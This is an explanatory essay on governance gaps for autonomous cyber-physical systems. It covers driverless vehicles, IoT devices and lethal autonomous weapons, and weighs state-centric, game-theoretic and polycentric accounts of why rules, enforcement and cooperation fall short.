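# Governance gaps around autonomous digital systems that act in the physical world

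## What these systems are and what powers states have over them

An autonomous cyber-physical system is a machine, or a set of linked machines, that senses its surroundings, uses software to make decisions and acts on the physical world with little or no human direction while it runs. Examples include driverless taxis, warehouse robots, delivery drones, weapons that select their own targets and some household devices. The term overlaps with the Internet of Things (IoT), which means physical objects that carry sensors, software and often motors or valves, and that exchange data over networks. It also overlaps with embodied AI, which means AI that controls a physical body such as a robot, vehicle or drone.

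Governing these systems means deciding who may use them and on what conditions, who pays when one injures someone, and what governments owe each other when a machine operating in one country is controlled from another. People disagree about why this is hard and what to do about it. Some blame the absence of any authority above sovereign states. Others favour polycentric governance, which is rule-making by many partly independent bodies, public and private. Still others think that states already have adequate tools and should use them. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of the machines and of what states can legally do.

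### From sensor to actuator

An ordinary electronic thermostat is a complete example of the mechanism. Its sensor measures the air in a room at 18 degrees. Its software compares that with the 20 degrees the resident chose and sends an electrical signal to an actuator, the part of a system that produces a physical effect. Here the actuator is a valve, which opens to let hot water into the radiator. The room warms up, and when the sensor measures 20 degrees, the software closes the valve. Engineers call this closed-loop control, meaning that the device changes the quantity it measures and then responds to the change.

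The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), written by a working group of engineers from industry, universities and government, sets out the general form of this loop. It defines a cyber-physical system as one that has a flow of decisions and either information coming in from the physical world, action going out to it, or both. This class is broad enough to include devices that only measure and report, but the systems that raise the hardest questions of governance also act.

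An internet connection lets the resident set the thermostat from a phone. It also lets the manufacturer read the room's temperature and replace the software overnight. The loop still runs in the living room, but the people who determine how it behaves may work on another continent, and the resident may never learn that they have changed it.

Larger systems stack such loops in layers. In NIST's description of a driverless car, a central computer coordinates the steering, the brakes and the powertrain, each of which is itself a cyber-physical system. A control unit at a junction may direct the cars by wireless signal, and a regional traffic centre may direct the control units. Different manufacturers are often responsible for different parts. The combined system can behave in ways that nobody designed into any single part. Engineers call this emergent behaviour, and the working group gives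 a traffic jam as an unwelcome example. Timing also matters much more than in office software. A correct brake command is still a failure if it arrives late, and investigators need accurate records of when each measurement and command occurred to reconstruct an accident.

### Degrees of autonomy

Autonomy is a matter of degree. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) starts from the idea of a machine that performs a task without human input, then separates three dimensions that people often conflate. The first is the relation between the machine and a person, who may have to approve each step ("in the loop"), may watch and be able to intervene ("on the loop"), or may be unable to intervene ("out of the loop"). The second is the machine's complexity, and the third is the task it performs. The paper gives the example of a toaster and a land mine, which both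 run on very simple switches with nobody in the loop but perform different tasks.

| System | What a person does while it runs | Complexity | What a mistake can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Nothing | From a single mechanical switch to software that learns a household's habits | A cold room |
| Driver assistance | Watches the road and corrects the system | Steers and controls speed, recognises only some hazards | A crash |
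| Driverless taxi | Rides as a passenger; staff may help from a distance | Performs the whole driving task within set limits | A crash, or a blocked road |
| Weapon that selects its own targets | Has set the target parameters beforehand; does not intervene in the selection | Anything from basic to advanced | An unlawful killing |

The thermostat ranks above the driver-assistance system on the first scale, because nobody supervises it, but it ranks last on the other two. A law that covers "autonomous" machines without naming the task will therefore include many harmless devices, and a law limited to sophisticated software may miss a crude weapon.

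The usual reference for cars is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard from an association of engineers that sorts driving features into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the feature steers and controls speed at the same time, while the driver watches for hazards and supervises. In plain terms, according to *Driving Automation Definitions*, anyone who still has to pay attention is still driving. At Level 3, the person may stop supervising but must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, which includes driverless taxis, nobody needs to supervise or respond. If something fails, the system itself brings the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition", for example by pulling over and stopping.

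A Level 4 feature does all this only within its operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its maker designed it for. Level 5 has no such limits. A Level 4 domain can be tiny, and driverless shuttles on enclosed airport tracks have met the definition for decades, so the level alone gives little idea of how capable a vehicle is.

The manufacturer determines a system's level of driving automation based on the role the design gives the human, whatever the human does in practice. SAE International considers a driver who stops watching the road while the system handles part of the driving to be neglecting the job.

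Diplomats negotiate separately on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), through a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, characterises such a weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still fits this description if a commander sets the target's parameters in advance.

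The convention's 128 parties agreed on a final set of elements on the night of 4 September 2026, as Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reported. Shortly before the adoption, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the chair stated for the record that the characterisation depends on what a system "is capable of". The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on the designer's purpose or the system's primary function. The chair also said that soldiers who pick out one particular formation have determined the targets themselves, but that a system is still within the characterisation if they name a class of objects and the system determines which members of the class to attack.

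A carmaker can place its product on the scale by deciding what it expects of the driver, but an arms maker cannot avoid the weapons characterisation by stating a limited purpose. The two texts differ partly because the engineers wanted a shared vocabulary and imposed no requirements, while the diplomats were preparing possible rules.

SAE International avoids the word "autonomous", partly because it hides whether a vehicle depends on outside communication for important functions. A vehicle that does would be better described as "cooperative". SAE also objects that autonomy in law means self-government, while driving software only runs algorithms and follows its users' commands. "Autonomous" is still common in diplomacy and ordinary speech. But SAE's point about outside communication matters because a machine can run with little human direction from minute to minute and still depend heavily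 on a distant company.

### Sovereignty, jurisdiction and anarchy

A sovereign state holds the highest legal authority on its own territory, and no other state may give it orders. It still has obligations to other states, most of which come from treaties it has accepted or from long-standing custom.

Jurisdiction is a state's legal power to make rules, judge cases and enforce the outcome. The power to enforce has the shortest reach. A parliament can pass a law about conduct abroad that does harm at home, and a court can give judgment against a foreign company, but police cannot seize a server in another country unless that country consents. In practice, a state can enforce its laws and judgments against a defendant abroad only if the defendant keeps money, staff or goods within its borders or the other government is willing to help.

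Scholars of international relations call the absence of any authority above sovereign states "anarchy", a term that does not imply disorder. Governments keep most of the agreements they make, so aircraft and mail can cross borders. But the world has no legislature that can bind an unwilling state, no court with automatic power over every dispute, and no police force to carry out such a court's judgments. The UN Security Council comes closest to such an authority because it can bind all UN members on matters of peace and security, but any of its five permanent members can veto a decision.

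Rules between states therefore depend largely on consent, whereas a state can command its citizens, who cannot set their own conditions on a law. The weapons talks illustrate this. In the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, nothing was agreed until everything was agreed. At the September session, Turkey's delegate accepted the text on the understanding that it created no new legal obligations and that any sentence containing "must" applied to each state only as far as its existing duties did.

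### The tools that states hold

State-centric tools are those that only states hold or that depend on states' consent. Six matter most for autonomous cyber-physical systems, and each is better suited to some of the ways these systems act than to others.

- Product rules set safety requirements, and type approval is the official certification of a product design before anyone may sell it. Both suit a manufacturer who finishes a design, shows it to officials and then builds copies. The design has to change slowly enough for the certificate to stay true. A state can reach foreign factories too, by making compliance a market access condition, a requirement that a product must meet before the state allows its sale, wherever it was made.
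- Civil liability lets an injured person claim compensation. The claimant has to name a defendant, prove what went wrong and find assets within a court's reach. Payment comes after the harm, sometimes years after, and it changes future conduct only if companies expect to pay.
- Criminal law needs a person, or in many countries a company, whose intent or carelessness a prosecutor can prove. Police must be able to reach the suspect and the evidence. Like civil liability it mostly works after the event, although the threat of punishment is there beforehand.
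- Export and import controls let officials stop or license goods, components and technical knowledge at the border. They work best when something identifiable crosses at a moment when somebody can check it. A crate of chips fits that picture. A software update that arrives over an ordinary internet connection does not, even if lawyers can draft a control that covers it.
- Treaties depend on governments that want to agree and that can each control the people and companies on their own territory. They are slow. The weapons experts had worked since 2023 on elements for a possible instrument, and when the wider membership met in November 2026, opposition from large arms producers including the US and Russia left open whether any future measures would bind, as reported in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).
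- State responsibility is the body of international law under which a state answers to other states for its own breaches. It requires attribution: establishing which person, company or state an act belongs to, in fact and in law. A private company's act does not normally count as the act of its home state unless that state directed or controlled it. It is a tool for the aftermath, and it can go no faster than the investigation.

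A state can also fall short by failing to restrain others. *New Tech, New Threats, and New Governance Challenges* (Kavanagh, 2019) describes voluntary UN norms on the use of information technology, including that states should prevent the use of their territory for internationally wrongful acts and should recognise how hard attribution is. The GGE on LAWS drafted firmer wording for weapons, saying that states "must" take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations by persons or on territory under their jurisdiction.

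All of these tools work on people and organisations. The experts' draft says that the laws of war impose obligations "on States, parties to armed conflict and individuals, not on machines". The tools also operate before the machine runs or after it has done harm, not during the seconds in which a sensor reading leads to a movement of the brakes. To affect what happens in those seconds, a state must get its rule into the design beforehand or make sure that someone can switch the machine off.

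Under the weapons draft, states would limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a system can carry out by itself. They would also keep the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention and ensure that it can be deactivated in time. For civilian products, the manufacturer usually sets the limits and controls the off switch. Scholars call this private ordering, meaning that companies set rules in practice through design, contracts, software updates and technical standards.

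### Five kinds of governance gap

A governance gap is a need for rules, responsibility, knowledge, enforcement or cooperation that no existing body meets adequately. What counts as adequate is a judgement, so two lawyers can read the same statute and disagree about whether there is a gap. It helps to specify which kind of need is unmet, because the remedies differ.

A governance gap may be a missing rule. For example, a country may require approval for every new car model but have no provision for software added after the sale. Parliament can fix this on its own. In other cases the rules exist, but several parties contributed to an incident and nobody can tell which of them is legally responsible. More legislation can help here too, but only if its drafters are willing to decide who is responsible.

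A regulator with enough legal power may still not know how to use it, because officials may be unable to see what the software does or may find out too late. Kavanagh observes that most innovation happens out of governments' view and often outpaces their ability to follow it. Kavanagh adds that companies often lack the means to think through the cross-border effects of their products, or do not invest in those means.

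Enforcement is weak when the rule is clear and the violator is known, but nobody can compel compliance. In Kavanagh's assessment, many states did not appear to uphold the norms they had endorsed for cyberspace. Cooperation fails when several governments each hold part of the solution but do not combine the parts. Kavanagh expected uncoordinated national rules to be ineffective for technologies with cross-border effects. This 2019 forecast covered information technology, biotechnology and space as well as AI, and it needs checking against particular cases.

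In cyberspace, as Kavanagh describes it, international law, political agreements, technical standards, national regulations and company policies all apply at once, and governments still dispute important parts of this combination. This suggests that missing rules are not the main problem.

### A fleet that brakes at once

A hypothetical case shows how the five kinds can diverge. A company in country A makes driverless vehicles, and a local firm operates a large fleet of them in a city in country B. One morning the company sends a software update from its servers in country A. The update takes effect in every vehicle at eight o'clock and classifies a harmless radar reflection from the road surface as an obstacle. Within seconds the whole fleet brakes hard.

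The sensors and brakes are working, but the software between them has a fault. Each vehicle then stops and stays put, as a designer would want a single vehicle in difficulty to do. The disruption from one stopped taxi could be contained within a few hundred metres of road, but when the entire fleet stops, the main roads close. This is the kind of emergent behaviour that worried the engineers in the NIST group.

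At eight o'clock, nobody in the city can tell whether an engineer made a mistake, a criminal broke into the company's servers, or the government of A ordered the stop.

The first example is a woman in an ordinary car who ran into the back of one of the vehicles and broke her wrist. She needs treatment, compensation and someone to claim it from. That could be the manufacturer, the local operator, whichever supplier wrote the radar software or perhaps an unknown intruder, and the operator's lawyers may also argue that she was following too closely. The gap she faces is unclear responsibility. (Whether there are cases in which nobody can fairly be held responsible, the so-called responsibility gap, is a separate dispute.) She also needs the vehicle's records, with reliable times, which the manufacturer holds. If the right defendant has no assets in B, she faces weak enforcement as well.

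The city's needs are more urgent and have little to do with blame. Ambulances cannot get through, and the traffic office needs to know where the vehicles are, whether it is safe to push them aside, whether they will start moving again without warning, and whom to call. This lack of knowledge is worst in the first minutes, when the information would help most. A missing rule may be behind it, if no law gives the city the right to a contact person or the power to order a fleet to clear a road.

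The national regulator in B certified this model some time ago, based on software the vehicles no longer run. If B's law has no provision for later updates, the problem is a missing rule. If the law does require notice of updates and the company ignored it, the problem is enforcement, since the engineers and the servers are in A. The regulator can suspend the approval and shut the company out of the market, but that takes days or weeks, whereas the update took seconds. Scholars call this kind of delay governance lag. Cutting the vehicles off from the company's servers would be quicker, but it would also block the repair, which has to arrive over the same connection that delivered the fault.

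The government of B needs to know whether the cause was a mistake or an order from the government of A. A mistake is a matter for safety inspectors and insurers, but B may call an order a breach of international law. The evidence that would settle the question is in A, where B cannot collect it. If the government of A is innocent, it wants to prove it, but to do so it must investigate one of its own companies and hand over records that may contain trade secrets or reveal weaknesses in software also used on its own roads. It might reasonably want assurances first about what B will do with those records. Neither government can compel the other. If they have no agreed procedure for sharing evidence quickly, or do not trust the one they have, cooperation fails, and each may act on its worst guess about the other.

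Only some of these problems are due to anarchy, the lack of a government above states. If the company, its engineers and its servers were all in country B, the failure of cooperation between governments would disappear, and so would much of the enforcement problem, because inspectors could arrive with a warrant. Three problems would remain, and would remain even under a world government: the woman with the broken wrist would still have to work out which firm must pay her, the traffic office would still have nobody to telephone, and the regulator's certificate would still describe software that the vehicles no longer use.

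Suppose instead that the company stays in A and investigators find that A's government ordered the update. Almost everything then depends on the relation between the two states, including the woman's claim, which state immunity may block. Under that rule, the courts of one country generally do not hear suits against another country.

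## The case that states without a central authority cannot close the gaps

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that states have to look after themselves because no authority above them will. He called this a self-help system. He also thought that when states can gain by cooperating, each asks which of them will gain more, since a rival can turn the larger share into military strength.

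On this view, governments may all want secure household devices, safe autonomous vehicles and limits on autonomous weapons, yet fail to get them because none can make the others keep an agreement. The argument relies on three mechanisms: free-riding on other states' safety rules, the security dilemma, and competition to attract industry with lax rules.

### Free-riding

In 2016, the Mirai malware took over internet-connected cameras and other devices and used them to flood websites with traffic. Zwitter (2017) put the number of infected devices at more than 1.2 million. The owner of an infected camera usually doesn't know it is infected, and the victim of the attack may be on another continent. A state that forces its industry to secure such devices therefore protects foreigners as well as its own residents, but bears the whole cost.

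Suppose two states can each require secure devices. Imposing the requirement costs a state 6 and benefits each of the two states by 4.

| | B complies | B does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −2, B gets 4 |
| **A does not comply** | A gets 4, B gets −2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

When either state complies, both gain 4 and the one that complies loses 6. If B complies, A gets 2 by complying and 4 by not complying. If B does not comply, A gets −2 by complying and 0 by not complying. A is therefore better off by 2 if it does not comply, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both end up with 0 when both could have had 2. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. Explaining the situation to the two governments would not help, because they already understand it.

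A legislature above both states could solve the problem by fining any state that fails to comply. With the payoffs in the table, any fine larger than 2 would make compliance the better choice for each state, whatever the other does. The pessimists mean this kind of legislature when they say that a central authority is missing.

The result depends, though, on how the cost compares with the benefit each state keeps. If the requirement cost 3, each state would gain 1 by acting alone and would need no persuading. A large country with many potential victims keeps more of the benefit at home, so it may already gain by acting alone. Free-riding is a problem for expensive rules whose benefits mostly go abroad. It cannot explain why a city's traffic office has no emergency contact for a stalled fleet, since the city would get nearly all the benefit of requiring one.

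### The security dilemma

Two states can also fail to cooperate when neither wants to exploit the other. Jervis (1978) explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. A homeowner can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors. But the large navy Britain needed to protect its shipping lanes could also raid other states' coasts and cut off their colonies, whatever Britain intended.

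Jervis illustrated the logic with Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, and they all prefer the stag to a rabbit. But a hunter who suspects that another will leave to chase a rabbit does better to chase one first. Once somebody voices this suspicion, it becomes more reasonable for everyone. A government has another reason to worry, because even a friendly neighbouring government cannot bind its successors.

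A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis reprinted, shows how officials can reason their way into this. It compared what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, and concluded that Britain should build, without considering the case in which neither did. Railways carry grain as well as troops, and the purpose of much autonomous machinery is just as ambiguous. For example, software that lets one operator direct a hundred drones is useful for both inspecting and attacking pipelines.

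Speed probably makes the dilemma worse. For Jervis, the fear of being exploited drives it most strongly, so a state that can survive being cheated can wait before reacting. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait for a continental aggressor to show its intentions, but Austria could not because it had strong powers all around it. Fast automated attacks put more countries in Austria's position. States can automate their defences too, but Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* that autonomous cyber-defence systems often have no real-time override, because they are meant to react at machine speed. A neighbour then has to worry about the system's errors as well as its owner's intentions.

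Jervis did not think that anarchy made conflict inevitable, and he spent most of the article on what eases the dilemma. It eases when defence is easier than attack, when others can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, and when being cheated does little harm. Anarchy is present whether or not these conditions hold, so it cannot by itself explain why some rules fail. Reassurance is also not always the right policy. Jervis noted that the British in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, partly because of what they believed had caused the previous war.

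The security dilemma argument applies mainly to weapons and to civilian machines that a foreign power could turn into weapons. Few governments feel threatened by driverless taxis on a neighbour's streets.

### Competition for industry

A state can benefit from its neighbour's safety rules without matching them, and it can also use its own lax rules to attract the neighbour's factories and test sites. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) warn in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that competition could lead states to weaken regulation to benefit their firms, and that firms without strong rules would cut corners on safety.

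In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) goes further and argues that governments often have reason to rely on powerful technology companies instead of constraining them, because the companies add to national power. Reis takes the example of the internet from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. The US could have worked with other states to regulate the internet, but preferred to leave it in private hands and exploit its own near-monopoly on the flow of information.

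This is the least well supported of the three mechanisms. Trager and colleagues offer a forecast, and Reis offers a position paper about incentives, but neither measures how often a state has loosened a safety rule to win an investor. There are certainly cases. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving test cars, and the company promptly took them to Arizona, whose governor had publicly welcomed them. But both states are under a federal government that could have set one rule for the whole country and had not, so having a central authority is not enough to prevent lax rules.

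Companies do not always push for weaker rules. A firm that faces strict regulation at home may want its foreign competitors to face the same. Trager and colleagues suggest this helps explain why US industry supported the Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer. Designing a product to meet many different national rules also costs money.

### What changes when the game repeats

The main reply to the pessimists starts from the fact that real governments deal with each other year after year, whereas the states in the payoff table choose only once. In *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, Axelrod and Keohane (1985) trace cooperation largely to how far the parties' interests overlap, how much the future matters to them, and how many of them there are.

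Suppose that the two states face the same choice every year. Each complies until the other fails to, after which neither ever complies again. Let d, the discount factor, be the value today of receiving 1 next year. A patient government has a d close to 1, and a government that expects to lose office soon may have a much lower one. Complying forever is worth

2 + 2d + 2d² + … = 2/(1 − d).

Cheating brings a state 4 in the first year and nothing afterwards, while complying is worth 2/(1 − d) in total. Complying is therefore at least as good as cheating when d is at least 0.5. When d is 0.9, complying is worth 20 and cheating is still worth 4. The prospect of losing the other state's compliance has the same effect as a fine from a world government.

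The calculation shows that cooperation can last once it exists, but not that it will begin, because two states that each expect the other to cheat have no reason to start cooperating.

The same arithmetic can include Waltz's worry about who gains more. If each state counts half of the other's gain as a loss to itself, mutual compliance is worth 1 a year to each and cheating on a compliant partner is worth 5, so compliance lasts only if d is at least 0.8. If each state counts the other's whole gain as its own loss, mutual compliance is worth nothing and no amount of patience will sustain it. But if allies count half of each other's gain as their own, cheating brings no advantage even in a single year. The reply to the pessimists is therefore convincing for states on good terms and much less so for rivals.

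International institutions can make cooperation more likely without having authority over states. Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* that they are useful to self-interested states because they supply information and make agreements easier to reach. A dominant state can help set them up, as the US did after the Second World War, but in Keohane's view cooperation can outlast that state's dominance. Police cooperation offers a small example. Zwitter, who used the phrase "digital anarchy" for the difficulty of applying territorial laws online, also described how police from seven countries together shut down two of the largest illegal markets on the dark web.

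### Breaches that hide in software

So far each state has learned of a breach within the year. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, stressed that reciprocity depends on a state's ability to tell cooperation from cheating (recognition) and to respond in kind (control). If a breach stays hidden for four years, the cheating state collects 4 each year, and the d needed for compliance rises from 0.5 to about 0.84. If it stays hidden for ten years, the d needed is about 0.93.

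Arms control has often relied on counting things, such as missile silos, that satellites can photograph. A photograph cannot show how much a drone decides for itself. Two drones that look identical may differ only in a software setting that controls whether they wait for an operator's approval before firing. To check that setting, inspectors would need to read the code and confirm that the drone in front of them runs it. They would also need to know about every later update, which the owner could install as soon as the inspectors leave.

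Even complete access might not be enough. Trager and colleagues note that the abilities of the most advanced AI models can be hard to predict, and that some tests require access to a model's internal workings. States and companies have good reasons to refuse that access. Some countries probably used the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, to learn technical secrets, and Trager and colleagues expect countries to be tempted to do the same with AI.

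Jervis thought inspection was worthwhile because it relieves immediate fears and gives warning, even though it can never guarantee another state's future intentions. He also recommended splitting one large bargain into many small ones, so that each side can see whether the other has kept its word before much is at stake. For example, two regulators could begin by exchanging records of individual accidents, long before either let the other examine source code.

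Some products are much harder to inspect than others. Anybody can buy a household camera and check whether it still accepts a factory password, then check again after an update, so breaches of the rule in the payoff table would be fairly easy to find. Weapons, where the security dilemma is worst, are also the hardest to inspect, because armies do not sell their drones to foreign laboratories and the relevant setting may be observable only in combat.

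A faulty software update can look exactly like a deliberate breach, so two states that permanently end cooperation after one breach could do so over an accident. A workable agreement needs milder penalties and time for explanations, but both make cheating slightly more attractive.

### A treaty, an agency or a certificate

A binding treaty would at least define what counts as a breach and make each government's promise public, but it would change governments' incentives only if it also provided for inspections and penalties for violators. Negotiators must also choose between wide membership and strict rules. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) cites the Paris Agreement on climate change, whose drafters kept the legal obligations few so that a US president could join without the Senate. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on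 AI for signature in 2024, but it does not cover national defence, and the weapons talks have yet to produce a treaty.

Others would give the task to a central agency. Cihon and colleagues studied the history of international organisations to see what a central body for AI would gain and lose, though they do not advocate one. The main gain is authority. Separate bodies can work against each other, as when the Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, to replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The World Trade Organization, by contrast, became so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. One agency also costs less to attend than ten, which matters to poor countries and campaign groups.

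The main loss from centralizing authority is speed. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs, while the trade round that began in 1986 took 91 months to reach a 38% cut among 125 parties. A central body can also adapt badly to new problems, and it gives lobbyists a single target. Cihon and colleagues worry most about locking in a poor design, which they think could be worse than having no central body.

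The strongest objection to this case is that the obstacle may be political and have little to do with the lack of a central authority. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund had US support from the beginning, and their strength may reflect American power. Countries with a technological lead have mostly opposed bans on autonomous weapons and a convention on cyberwarfare, and would presumably resist an agency with the power to impose either. Waltz, whose theory provides much of the case for such an agency, did not want one because he thought the prospect of a world government would lead states to prepare for a civil war over who controlled it.

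The record since then supports the doubters. Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, the US blocked it, and the discussion moved to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The result was the Global Partnership on AI, which cannot make binding rules. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue between governments, but neither can inspect a company or order a state to do anything.

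Trager and colleagues propose an arrangement between a treaty and a world regulator, in which an International AI Organization would check whether each country's regulators apply agreed minimum standards. It would certify countries rather than companies. Members would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips and other inputs. Aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering already use versions of this method.

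In the payoff table, losing access to a market has the same effect as the fine. Any loss worth more than 2 makes compliance the better choice. But each state would rather leave the cost of a trade dispute to the others, so it is unclear who would punish violators. The proposal addresses this by making the trade limits a condition of certification. A member would have to write them into its own law. Enforcement would then happen by default, and stopping it would take political effort.

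In the example of the fleet that brakes at once, country B would admit the vehicles only if A's regulator had a certificate for supervising software updates. B's officials would then have a counterpart to call, and the company would show its code only to its own government. This seems better than anything a general treaty would offer, although the certificate's value would depend on A's willingness to investigate its own manufacturer honestly.

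Such a scheme needs agreed standards, assessors everyone trusts, and enough large markets taking part for exclusion from them to be a real penalty. It also needs a way to control software, which Trager and colleagues admit is harder to stop at a border than goods. The scheme could collapse if a few key markets left, and the largest markets belong to rivals with differing interests. The proposal leaves out military systems and focuses on the most advanced general-purpose AI models, though its method could extend to vehicles or robots. Trager and colleagues hoped that governments would agree on a structure within six months of a global summit. Britain hosted that summit in November 2023, and at the end of 2026 there is still no certifying organisation of this kind and no central agency for AI with binding powers.

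### Are autonomous cyber weapons outside the law?

An enforcement body would be of little use without a law to enforce, and Nayak and colleagues come close to saying that there is none for autonomous cyber weapons. They define these as cyber systems that choose their own targets and actions within limits set by a state, without a person approving each engagement. Such a weapon needs no actuators of its own because it can use the victim's. Among the operations they examine, Industroyer cut power to part of Kyiv for an hour in 2016 by sending commands to grid equipment, and Triton attempted to disable the safety systems of a Saudi petrochemical plant. They argue that when states use these weapons against civilian infrastructure, the harm falls "outside every existing framework".

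That claim is too strong, because the law of armed conflict requires the parties to distinguish civilian from military objects, take precautions, and refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. These duties still apply when software chooses the target. Nayak and colleagues accept that this law binds states and covers harm to civilians, and that anything a state's own military cyber command does counts as an act of the state, whether a person or a machine carried out the step. Legal attribution is harder when a state works through a private group, because even paying for the operation, equipping the group and choosing its targets may not amount to the control that the International Court of Justice requires.

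The law of armed conflict applies only during an armed conflict. NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine in 2017, came from a country already fighting there, whereas the Stuxnet attack on Iranian centrifuges happened in what most people would call peacetime. Other rules apply in peacetime, including the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, but governments disagree about which cyber operations break them.

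The meaning of "attack" is also in dispute. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an unofficial study of how international law applies to cyber operations, records that its experts could not agree on whether disabling something without physically damaging it is enough. Wrecking a centrifuge clearly counts, but the experts were divided on cases like immobilizing a city's taxis without damaging them.

States that have joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review whether new weapons are legal. According to Nayak and colleagues, none of them has publicly reviewed an AI cyber weapon. Some may have done so in secret.

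The paper's numerical test does not fill the gap in its argument. It rates human control over each operation from 0 to 1, based on how well the state understood the system, could predict it, could stop it, had time to intervene and could audit it afterwards. Eleven documented operations score between 0.19 and 0.66, below the threshold of 0.875 for a target that is 85% likely to be civilian. Nayak and colleagues describe the weights and scores as illustrative. Even if the scores are right, they show that states had poor control over their weapons, not whether any law applied. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into US infrastructure, has the highest score, but it is doubtful that it was an autonomous weapon, because Microsoft described it in 2023 as hands-on work at a keyboard.

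There is much better evidence that enforcement is weak. NotPetya caused an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries. The US charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and related operations in 2020, but Nayak and colleagues found that no state had been held to account. Cihon and colleagues wrote in 2020 that AI-enabled cyber warfare had "no clear coverage" in international law, which is more accurate than saying it has no coverage.

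Nayak and colleagues offer model treaty language that would make a state responsible for harm done by an autonomous cyber system it had authorised. The state could escape responsibility by showing that the system met the threshold for human control and that the harm came from an action outside its programmed limits. Existing law gives a state no such excuse when one of its own organs exceeds its instructions, so the clause could leave victims worse off on this point.

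## The case for governing through many bodies rather than states alone

A treaty or world agency can do nothing until governments agree to create it, so supporters of polycentric governance would rather start with bodies that already make decisions about networked machines, such as standards committees, manufacturers, internet providers, emergency response teams and national regulators. They think these bodies could close many of the gaps by working together better, with states as one kind of participant among several.

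### Four years among the diplomats

Carr and Lesniewska's *Internet of Things, cybersecurity and governing wicked problems* (2020) argues that many bodies, rather than states alone, should govern devices that act on the physical world. It draws on work in PETRAS, a British research programme on Internet of Things (IoT) security. Between 2016 and 2019, the researchers attended cybersecurity meetings at the UN, the OECD, the European Union and the World Economic Forum, a foundation that brings business and political leaders together. They asked diplomats and officials there how the IoT would affect international peace.

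They also analysed the positions of eight international organisations and reviewed 58 research projects in 26 countries, few of which dealt with the security problems the IoT would cause for states. They ran five workshops for policy officials and the engineers who respond to security incidents, four at the UN's yearly Internet Governance Forum and one at a British conference.

The IoT featured in only three written submissions to the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on cybersecurity, which is separate from the group on autonomous weapons. One expert called the subject a low priority, another pointed out that the UN Charter already sets out how to determine a threat to peace, and the third wrote that developing countries would need help with their policies. In 2017 the expert from a technologically advanced country said that the IoT might make jurisdiction over data unclear, but concluded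 that this was too complex for the group to discuss.

In other forums, officials talked mostly about surveillance and the money to be made from the IoT. Carr and Lesniewska were more worried about large-scale physical danger, such as every black cab in London losing its steering at the same moment, a failure similar to a whole fleet braking at once. They found that even at the Internet Governance Forum, which attracts both diplomats and engineers, the two groups could spend a week in the same building and rarely interact.

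This is good evidence that diplomats neglected the subject, but weaker evidence that technical advice would have changed their minds. The interviews were partly informal, the article gives no tally of the answers, and people who came to workshops on the gap between engineers and officials probably already thought it mattered. A government can also call a subject too complex because it does not want to negotiate. When the cyber experts failed to reach consensus in 2017, they disagreed about how international law applies to cyber operations, a question engineers could not have settled.

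### Super-wicked problems and the climate comparison

In 1973 the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber described "wicked" problems, which people cannot agree how to define and can never finally solve. Carr and Lesniewska put the security of the IoT in a worse class, the "super-wicked" problem. It has four marks:

- Time is running out.
- The central authority needed to deal with the problem is weak or does not exist.
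- Those who cause the problem are also trying to solve it.
- People discount the future irrationally, so they keep putting off a response.

The first mark fits quite well. Many cheap sensors lack the capacity for passwords or software updates, so every year of delay adds machines that nobody can repair. The third also fits, since manufacturers help write the standards for their own products. The fourth is doubtful, because a manufacturer that skips security is usually free-riding, which is rational.

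Not every problem with the IoT is wicked. If every camera of one model leaves the factory with the same password, both the fault and the remedy are simple. Carr and Lesniewska partly allow for this when they recommend "taming" a wicked problem by dealing with one piece of it at a time. Still, the "wicked" label makes it easier for officials to keep discussing a fault they could fix.

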